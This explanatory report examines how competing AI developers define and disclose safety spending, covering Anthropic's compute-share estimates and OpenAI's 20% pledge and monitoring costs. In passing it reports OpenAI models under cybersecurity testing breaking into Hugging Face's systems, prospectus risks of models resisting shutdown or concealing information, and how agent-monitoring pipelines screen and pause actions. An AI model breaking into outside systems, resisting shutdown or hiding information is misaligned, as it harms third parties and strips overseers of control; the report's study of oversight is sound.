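# Common reporting categories for safety spending across competing AI developers

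## Safety budgets, shared categories and who keeps control

Companies that develop advanced AI models spend some of their money, computing capacity and staff time on keeping those models from doing harm, and some have published how much. Their figures are hard to compare because each company decides for itself what counts as safety, what unit to measure it in and what total to divide it by. Organisations in other fields have dealt with this problem by adopting shared categories, which are spending headings that several organisations define and report in the same way. Rival AI developers could in principle do the same.

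Firms that share reporting categories would each still decide how much to spend on what. Two firms could agree on what counts as "security work" and continue to spend very different amounts on it.

People often confuse three kinds of agreement between firms: to use common definitions, to disclose figures, and to spend a certain amount, such as a common minimum. Firms can agree on definitions without publishing anything, and they can disclose figures without common definitions, as they do now. OpenAI's 20% pledge and the compute shares in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, do not rest on any common account of what safety work is. Comparable figures require common definitions and disclosure, but no agreement on how much to spend. An agreement on spending would take part of the allocation out of each firm's hands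 and raise harder questions of competition law.

### The work in question

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to understand and reduce the harm they could do. In one branch, interpretability, a researcher might trace which internal parts of a model become active when it gives a false answer, to learn why it gave that answer. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) lists interpretability alongside several other branches, including robustness (how a model behaves in situations unlike its training) and oversight of systems that can produce convincing but false output.

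Evaluation work means testing models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, whether the developer or an outsider runs the tests. A tester might check whether an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network. Evaluation is hard to separate cleanly from safety research because the same team often develops new tests, which looks like research, and reruns existing ones before a release, which looks more like quality control.

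Security work protects model weights, code and systems from theft, misuse or escape. The weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who copies them has the model. One example of security work is moving the weights to machines that only a handful of staff can access.

Developers already use roughly this vocabulary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Such policies set out how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and which security measures and deployment safeguards it will apply. But they are commitments about conduct, and a cost heading must be defined more precisely than a commitment. For example, one deployment safeguard is a filter that checks every customer's request for signs of weapons-making. The filter is not research,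 doesn't test the model, and runs each time a customer uses the product, so one firm could reasonably book it as safety and another as a cost of serving customers.

### What company accounts separate

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, has broken down the spending of three developers for which it found enough information. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports. The table shows amounts in millions of US dollars, and "inference" means running finished models.

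| Epoch AI's breakdown | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

None of these headings is specific to safety. A safety researcher's salary falls under "staff", her experiments under "R&D compute", and an outside tester's fee presumably under "other". Nobody could work out a safety budget from these categories, even if every figure were accurate.

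The Anthropic column is also out of date. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus for a share listing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, which implies costs of about $12.65 billion, some 30% above Epoch AI's total. Compute explains little of the gap, since Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts it at $7.3 billion for the year, against $6.8 billion in the table. Accounting may explain part of the rest, because Epoch AI worked back from a reported loss that leaves out depreciation. Even so, two reasonable totals for one company's costs in a single year differ by almost $3 billion.

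Anthropic's prospectus does not seem to make its safety spending any more visible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's three main costs are serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

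### Units and bases

A company can measure its safety effort in money, compute or staff, and the three measures can give different results. If 100 of a firm's 2,000 employees work on safety, that is 5% by headcount. Their share of the firm's compute may be well under 1% if they mostly read model outputs and write papers, or far above 5% if they train large experimental models.

Developers can measure compute in dollars, in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in the number of operations the chips perform. The price of a chip-hour varies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for the chips it studies, so a million chip-hours could cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. The number of operations per chip-hour also varies, because some work uses chips more efficiently. Experiments leave chips idle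 between runs, or tied up in failed jobs and debugging, while engineers tune a final training run to keep the hardware busy. If one team gets 30% of a chip's theoretical peak and another gets 10%, the first gets three times as many operations for the same money. Safety research consists largely of experiments, so its share of compute would probably look smaller in operations than in dollars.

A safety percentage also depends on its base, the total against which the share is taken. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's bill for all compute at $8.95 billion and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. Revenue and operating loss for the same months imply operating costs of about $17 billion. If, for illustration, $1 billion of the compute went to safety, that would be 17% of the compute for training, research and internal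 use, 11% of all compute, and 6% of operating costs. A press officer would choose the first figure and a critic the last, and both would be accurate, so readers learn very little from a percentage unless its base is stated.

Some bases are more ambiguous than others. "The cost of training the model", for example, may mean only the cost of the final run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs accounted for about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. A $50 million safety programme would have equalled 10% of spending on final runs, but only 1% of spending on R&D compute.

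The reporting period also matters when spending grows this fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. If the company had held our imaginary safety programme steady at $500 million a quarter, the programme's share of all compute spending would have dropped from 11% to about 5%.

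### Joint costs

Often nobody can separate safety spending from other spending, because it is a joint cost that serves safety and another purpose at once. The examples so far have assumed that the safety spending can be identified.

Training on human preferences is the clearest case of spending that serves both safety and the commercial product. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Raters who prefer honest answers and refusals of dangerous requests push the model towards safer behaviour. The same raters also prefer clear and useful answers, which customers pay for.

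A firm that spends $100 million on this training could book the whole sum as safety, arguing that the model would be unfit for release without it. It could also book nothing, since it would have needed the training anyway to have a product. If a fifth of the comparisons concerned harmful requests, it could book $20 million. Or it could count only what it spent beyond the cost of a purely commercial version, which it would have to estimate because it never built one. An honest accountant could defend any of these methods, so without a shared rule, two rival firms could report figures $100 million apart for identical work.

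The problem reaches beyond preference training. Security work protects the public from stolen models and also protects the company's most valuable trade secret. Tests of what a model can do inform the product team as well as the safety team. This overlap also matters for policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed-share rules that Gan tests, committing to a safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, except where the safety work also advances capability.

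### Why people want the figures, and what the figures cannot tell them

The most immediate use of shared categories is checking pledges. When a company promises a share of its resources to safety, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the promise unless the company specified what counts as safety, the unit of measurement and the total from which the share is calculated.

Investors and governments have their own reasons to want safety spending reported. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it tells prospective shareholders in its registration statement that it must balance their financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A shareholder might want to know what that purpose costs. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that developers hold safety information that others lack, and that reporting it to government,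 industry and civil society would make new risks easier to see.

Developers also fear that their rivals spend less on safety. Bengio and colleagues write that, without research breakthroughs, a developer must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors willing to take more risks. A firm that suspects its rivals of underspending has a reason to underspend too. Publishing comparable figures could ease the race if they showed this suspicion to be wrong, but would make it worse if they confirmed it.

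The main objection is that spending measures effort, not safety. A firm can spend heavily on research that leads nowhere, while a better-run rival gets further on half the money and looks negligent by comparison. Bengio and colleagues, who want much more spending, concede that they do not know whether technical work can solve the main problems in time. In Gan's model, with the same baseline budget, extra safety compute taken from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under a pessimistic assumption and from 25% to 14% under a milder one. These figures are model outputs, not forecasts, but a reader who knew only the budget could not tell whether the remaining risk was 51% or 14%.

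This objection is right, and it rules out treating a spending share as a safety score. The figures can still help show whether a company made the effort it promised. There is also no good measure of outcomes to replace them, since tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot reliably show that a model lacks one. A more practical worry is that firms may relabel their spending once people watch the number. Moving existing spending under the safety heading is the easiest way to raise the share, and it doesn't change what anyone does. Joint costs give firms many opportunities to do this.

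### The call for one-third

The best-known demand for a specific amount comes from the same *Science* paper. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They had already made this call in an earlier version, titled "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which The Decoder covered.

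The call to spend a third on safety is loose as a spending rule. The signatories describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but if capabilities took the other two thirds, safety would get half as much as capabilities. Their list of qualifying work includes evaluation, but also methods to reduce bias, which many safety budgets would leave out. It omits protection of model weights, though the paper later lists information security among the things governments should be ready to require. The base, R&D spending, is clear enough to try a calculation. Using Epoch AI's older estimate of Anthropic's R&D compute, a third would have been about $1.4 billion in 2025, before adding a third of the researchers' pay.

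Outsiders cannot tell from accounts like those above whether any company has reached a third. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of compute, rather than of budgets, for customers and for "transparent safety research" in 2026. The budget and compute proposals both concern how much to allocate, and both would need agreed definitions before anyone could enforce them.

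### Who has proposed common headings

No industry body or standards organisation has prominently proposed shared categories for safety spending. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of leading AI developers, has asked for clearly scoped definitions in a related area, incident reporting, to separate events that a company must report from lesser anomalies or near-misses. So the industry accepts that reporting needs common terms, at least for incidents.

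*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes closest to a scheme of shared categories. It proposes that each company log all the compute it uses in a database, recording the chip-hours, type of chip, model and type of work for each workload. The company would then weight the different chips to make them comparable, sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and publish each category's share. This settles both the unit, which is weighted chip-hours, and the base, which is all the compute the company uses. One supplement covers where capabilities research ends and other research begins, and another covers the ways a company could cheat.

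Their purpose, however, is to verify a slowdown, and the categories were chosen for that. In one of their example disclosures, a company under such a slowdown spends 20% of its compute on capabilities research and 51% on serving customers. Any safety research falls within the remaining 29%, along with all other uses of the company's compute.

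## Anthropic's 2026 figure for safety's share of compute

Anthropic has published safety's share of its research compute, a figure that Dean and Larsen's example disclosure does not separate from the remainder. In its post of 17 September 2026, the company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. It estimated that safety's share was about 12% for research driven by AI agents.

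The post also covered how much of Anthropic's research its model Claude carries out and how well the company oversees the AI agents working on its systems. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the measurements as tools for such a slowdown. Anthropic's aim was therefore to show where its compute goes and how that changes, not to draw up safety accounts. This helps explain why it gave a share of compute instead of a sum of money.

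### What Anthropic counted as safety

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), interpretability and evaluation as examples of the safety work, but not security work such as protecting model weights. A rival that counted security as safety could report a higher share for the same activity.

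Anthropic calls its estimates conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The effect of this rule depends on how much work serves both aims. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chip-hours for research, with 60 going to work mainly for safety, 100 to work that serves safety and capability equally, and 840 to capability. Under Anthropic's rule, safety's share is 6%. Splitting the joint work evenly would make it 11%, and counting all of the joint work as safety would make it 16%. Readers can't work out the amount of joint work from Anthropic's 6%, so the true range could be wider than this or much narrower.

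"Equally" is also a matter of judgement. A job judged to be 55% about safety presumably counts in full, while one judged at 45% doesn't count at all. If a few large workloads are close to the threshold, a small change in judgement could move the total substantially. The rule makes the estimate conservative only about ties. The 6% could still be too high if researchers described their projects generously, for example by calling an experiment "robustness" when it mostly helped the product.

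Even so, this is a sensible rule for anyone drafting shared categories. It is short, and it keeps doubtful cases out of the category that makes the company look better, which leaves less room for relabelling. But it only makes figures comparable if rivals use it too.

### What a week of compute leaves out

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, a hypothetical firm spends $900 million on research compute and $300 million on researchers. Safety gets 6% of the compute, or $54 million, and a fifth of the researchers' pay, or $60 million. The total of $114 million is 9.5% of the firm's $1.2 billion research budget, well above safety's share of compute. To make the same correction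 for Anthropic, a reader would need to know what share of its research staff works on safety.

The choice of week also affects the figure, because research compute rises and falls as large training runs start and end. If safety work used a steady 60 units a week while all research varied between 800 and 1,200, safety's share would vary between 7.5% and 5% with no change in the safety work. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a year of weekly or monthly figures would show how typical the July week was. The company also expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate on slowing down.

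### Two numbers, three readings

Reporters disagreed about what the 6% and the 12% measured. Most of them, including Soni, Infobae, Business Today and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, wrote that safety accounted for 6% of all compute for AI research and 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* interpreted the 6% as most reporters did, but described the 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research on any subject.

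| Report | What the 6% measures | What the 12% measures |
|---|---|---|
| Soni, Mint, Infobae, Business Today | Safety's share of compute for AI research | Safety's share of compute for AI-driven research |
| Ghaffary | Lower end of the share of computing resources spent on safety monitoring | Upper end of the same share |
| EconoTimes | Safety's share of compute for AI research | AI-driven research's share of compute for AI research |

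Ghaffary's wording changes both the total the figure is a share of and the activity it covers. "Computing resources" sounds like all of Anthropic's compute, including the part that serves customers. The post also treats monitoring as a separate subject. Anthropic runs a program that screens every action its research agents are about to take, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. This screening is a running cost, much like a filter on customers' requests, and is distinct from alignment research or interpretability.

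Anthropic very probably meant safety's share of two different bases. Four reports besides EconoTimes' attach the 12% to safety, and Ghaffary, in giving a range, also treats it as a safety figure. EconoTimes' reading has some merit, because EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company would need to know that share before it could limit it.

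On that reading the two figures overlap, so adding them to get 18% would be a mistake. They also imply that AI-driven research used no more than about half of the research compute, because 12% of anything larger would exceed 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, then of every 100 units of research compute, 3 went to AI-driven safety work and another 3 went to safety work within the remaining 75. Safety's share of that remainder would be 4%, a third of its share of the AI-driven part. One possible reason for such a gap is that people still direct the largest training runs, which add a lot to total research compute but little to safety work.

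A rival that published 10% for AI-driven research could appear to devote a larger share of compute to safety than Anthropic, which published 6%, even though Anthropic's comparable figure is 12%.

### Could rivals publish the same figure?

Anthropic suggested that other developers regularly publish comparable measurements. Business Today reports that the company also acknowledged obstacles, including the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work. Wheatley writes that Anthropic set out its methods so that other developers could use them.

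Anthropic also argued that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This is true of the amount, since an auditor can check metered chip hours against the bill. But safety's share depends as much on the purpose of each workload, which a meter can't show, as on the hours.

Dean and Larsen's proposed log would record that purpose. Their example lists monitoring as a separate workload type from research, which would have prevented the confusion over "safety monitoring". They argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6% of compute, even if a company were under heavy pressure to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their purpose, because in their examples capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. The same error would be far too large for checking a safety share of 6%.

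Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators, embedded in the company, monitor measurements like these, but they may not be able to publish everything they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which dealt with the speed of research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also mentioned reserving compute for safety work as one possible measure. That would be a rule about allocating compute rather than reporting it.

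### Safety in the prospectus

Anthropic filed the public version of its prospectus on 26 October 2026, less than six weeks after the post. The document runs to 335 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. In it, Anthropic discusses safety at length, both as a risk and as a matter of governance. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of a draft and included the possibility that models might resist shutdown or conceal information. On the cover of the public version, Anthropic describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board and is run by people with no financial interest in the company.

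The three main cost headings are less informative, since safety research presumably falls under research and development. Tom's Hardware lists several blanks that an amended filing would normally fill, such as third-quarter revenue and total purchase commitments, but filling them would not reveal what Anthropic spends on safety.

In a close and critical reading of the prospectus, the newsletter thezvi complains that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. An investor can't use the three main cost headings to test that complaint in dollars, nor could Anthropic use them to rebut it.

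The share is hard to calculate partly because all of Anthropic's workloads use the same pool of compute, so safety work has no separate bill. The same chip might process customers' requests during the day and run a safety experiment at night, and someone then has to decide what the experiment cost.

There are at least three ways to calculate the experiment's cost. An accountant could charge it for its share of the chip's hours, say $10 million in total. A manager could argue that it cost almost nothing, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and would have paid for the chip anyway. The third way is to count lost sales, because Anthropic tells investors that customers want more compute than it has, so it could have sold those hours. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or nearly $7 in revenue for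 every dollar spent. At that average rate, the experiment would have cost up to $68 million in lost sales, though the loss could be smaller because the last extra hour of compute may well earn less than the average.

Anthropic also uses a mix of chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and does not give the percentage split between them. It pays more per unit when it buys extra capacity at short notice. If safety researchers mostly used older or cheaper chips, 6% of the chip-hours would be less than 6% of the bill.

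A firm with shared compute can still trace its safety costs if it records the purpose of each workload and applies a stated price to it. The July estimate suggests that Anthropic can already sort its workloads by purpose, at least for a week. Shared categories would also need a common pricing rule. The simplest is probably the average cost of a chip-hour, because it doesn't require guessing at lost sales.

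### Turning 6% into dollars

Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. As a rough conversion, 6% of that is about $0.36 billion.

Anthropic has not reported this sum, and several things could make it wrong:

- The 6% comes from one week in July, after the half-year had ended. If the average from January to June was 4%, the sum would be $0.24 billion, and if it was 8%, $0.47 billion.
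- The $5.93 billion covers internal use of Claude, some of which may have nothing to do with AI research. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute only.
- The $5.93 billion is itself an outside estimate. Tom's Hardware reached it by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers, and at most $640 million for free access to Claude, from the whole compute bill.

The sum also leaves out the pay of everyone who works on safety.

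In dollars, the 6% would be about $0.36 billion, or 4% of Anthropic's whole compute bill for the half-year and about 2% of its operating costs. A reader who relied on Ghaffary's wording would get a higher figure, between $0.54 billion and $1.07 billion, which is 6% to 12% of the whole bill.

The figure also gives a first idea of how far Anthropic is from the one-third that Bengio and colleagues called for. Its research compute alone would reach a third only if work serving safety and capability equally made up another 27% of the total and all of it counted as safety, which seems unlikely. But Bengio and colleagues called for a third of research budgets, which include salaries, and safety's share of salaries may well be higher.

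### The staff moves of November 2026

Anthropic's next disclosure, about staffing, came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that pre-training, the long first stage, would move from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

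Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from teams working on pre-training, running finished models, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

These moves are hard to interpret because Amodei's announcement, as reported, doesn't include how many people already worked in the four areas. Adding 100 people would be an increase of a third if there were 300 before, but a tenth if there were 1,000. The only available base is the whole company, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September according to thezvi, so the additional 100 are about 2% of all staff. That percentage is of little use for judging research, since the 5,300 also include salespeople, lawyers and accountants.

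The staff moves can't be matched to the compute share either. The new projects include security and monitoring, while the examples of safety work given in September were alignment, interpretability and evaluation. An engineer who moved to work on protecting model weights would count towards the 100 but might add nothing to the 6%.

It is also unclear how much the work will change. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, to make models better aligned. An engineer who built such environments for the reinforcement learning team in October could be building similar ones for an alignment project in December. This may be a real change of purpose, with different tasks and tests of success, or it may be close to relabelling, and a headcount can't distinguish the two.

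The training delay could also distort the compute share. If Anthropic used 1,000 units of research compute a week, 60 of them for safety, and the delay removed 200 units of training, safety's share would rise from 6% to 7.5% without any extra safety work. The company may give those chips to other research or to customers. But to interpret a higher figure for December, readers would need to know how much compute safety used as well as its share.

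Some of the other measures are hard to categorize. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These clusters also train and run the models, so only the extra cost of the restrictions is plausibly security spending. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the delays as costly. Any part of that cost that is lost revenue would never appear in a safety budget, even if rival developers carefully agreed on the categories.

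If Anthropic does what Amodei announced, a reader can reasonably infer that it gave up some speed and moved a noticeable number of skilled people. That isn't enough to work out what share of its staff or money now goes to safety, or whether that share is higher than a competitor's. The company could supply most of the missing information about staff by publishing headcounts for alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards from before and after the moves.

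## OpenAI's 20% pledge and its later figures

OpenAI promised a figure for its safety effort more than three years before Anthropic published its 6%, which was an estimate of what Anthropic had done in a past week. In *Introducing Superalignment*, a post of 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on a vast scale, which would require many chips.

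### What the pledge left open

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" limits the base to compute secured by July 2023, so chips OpenAI bought afterwards would not raise the amount it had pledged. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases.

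The difference grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023 and then doubled its capacity every year. A fifth of the original chips would be 2,000. Three years later, the company would have 80,000 chips, so those 2,000 would be 2.5% of its capacity, while a fifth of the total would be 16,000.

OpenAI's post did not state how much compute the company had secured, or how it would spread the 20% over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips, 20% in each year would give the team 2,000 chips for four years, or 8,000 chip-years. At 5% a year, it would get 500 chips, or 2,000 chip-years. It would also get 2,000 chip-years from 100 chips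 for three years and 1,700 in the fourth, but most of that compute would not arrive until the final year.

OpenAI was clearer about which work qualified, though not entirely clear. The compute was for "superintelligence alignment", and the company expected many teams to contribute, from developing methods to scaling them up to deployment. It described its work on the safety of current models, such as preventing misuse and bias, as additional to this. Research on controlling future systems would therefore count even if another team did it, but a filter for ChatGPT would not. Someone would still have to classify work in between, such as a method tested on today's models in the hope that it will work on later ones.

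### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all said it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and according to these sources it gave the team far less than the pledge implied. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

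Five of the sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. But another said the team had struggled for compute from the start.

All six spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or shares, so readers can't judge how much each knew. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The evidence against OpenAI is fairly strong, at least on what the team received.

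Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's public criticism. According to Kahn's account of their reply, they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical approaches to making future models safe. A company that shifted from safety research towards evaluation work in this way could increase its total safety compute while devoting less compute to the problem for which OpenAI had promised the 20%.

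### What OpenAI told the senators

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if it would not honour the commitment.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not one team. Because he answered yes, the senators' question did not require a percentage. Altman repeated the commitment the next day in a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US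 government early access* reproduces.

The pledge changed as people restated it:

| Statement | Base | Period | Qualifying work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by that date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, by any team |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Compute secured by July 2023 | Several years | AI safety across the company |
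| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts across the company |

OpenAI was right that it had not promised all the compute to one team, since it wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But Kwon and Altman both described a broader kind of work than the original announcement did. Under their wording, OpenAI could count a misuse filter for ChatGPT toward the pledge, although a year earlier it had treated such filters as separate from the pledged work.

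Altman also left out the date that fixed how much compute the 20% applied to. Taken literally, this made the pledge much larger, because a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would grow with every purchase. He probably didn't intend this, because he presented the post as a reminder of what OpenAI had said the previous July.

### Why nobody outside could settle it

Kahn's sources and OpenAI could all have been telling the truth. Suppose the pledge came to 2,000 chip-years, spread evenly at 500 a year. In the first year, the Superalignment team gets 100 and other teams use 450 on safety work of every kind. The Superalignment team would have good reason to complain, because it received only a fifth of the yearly amount. OpenAI could count all 550 chip-years and report that it is ahead of schedule.

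If only 150 of the other teams' 450 went to superintelligence alignment, OpenAI would have delivered 250 of the 500 it had pledged under the original wording. It could still reply that it planned to deliver the rest before the four years end in July 2027.

To decide between these accounts, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured, what schedule it had set, and how much each kind of safety work had used. OpenAI probably had much of this information, since it set compute budgets every quarter and ruled on individual requests for more, and so must have kept some record of who got what. The senators could ask for it, but a letter from senators does not compel a company to give a detailed answer.

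A similar dispute about long-term research arose in early 2026. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees described how OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those not working on language models often got too little or nothing. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that "long-term, foundational research" still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment. He described this research as hundreds of projects on questions beyond any single product, a category that could include safety research, capability research or both. As in the earlier dispute, employees complained about particular projects and an executive answered with a share of a much broader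 category.

### The 20% of August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, this one for the compute used to monitor its own models. The previous month, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, tightened its security and extended its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 August, put the monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored".

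The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Workloads that set off more alarms presumably need more of the compute-heavy investigation, which may be one reason the overhead varies substantially between workloads, as OpenAI notes.

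The base is narrower than "OpenAI's compute". For models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model, OpenAI requires the monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the model uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before the training process can reward it, but updating the model afterward also takes compute that isn't inference.

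The figure is the extra compute that monitoring needs, as a percentage of the compute used by the monitored work. If that work uses 100 units, the monitors need another 20, or a sixth of the combined 120. Their share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much of it the company monitors. If 20,000 of the 80,000 chips in the earlier example run monitored inference, the monitors need another 4,000, or 5% of the company's chips. If 5,000 do, the monitors need 1,000, or a little over 1%.

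Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of what it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first correctly gives the 20% relative to that compute cost, but then treats it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". That share would be too high even for a cluster that ran only monitored inference and the monitors.

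OpenAI could argue that some of this spending would have counted towards its 2023 pledge. The original research plan included using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and the company expected the work to extend to deployment. Developing a better monitor fits that plan well, but running it every day to prevent Astra from attacking networks looks more like the safety work on current models that OpenAI had treated as separate from the pledge.

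### Compute moved to safety

In August, Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to the new monitoring systems. In September, Chen told MIT Technology Review that 5% to 10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety work.

Chen's range describes the increase in safety work's share of OpenAI's compute, so readers can't calculate the new share without knowing the original one. If safety work used 2% of compute before the move, it would use 7% to 12% afterwards, while a starting share of 15% would rise to 20% to 25%.

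The range most naturally refers to all of OpenAI's compute. If Chen meant only the compute for training new models, and that was half of the total, the shift would be 2.5% to 5% of all compute. The dates also matter, because a shift that OpenAI made during a pause in training may shrink once training resumes.

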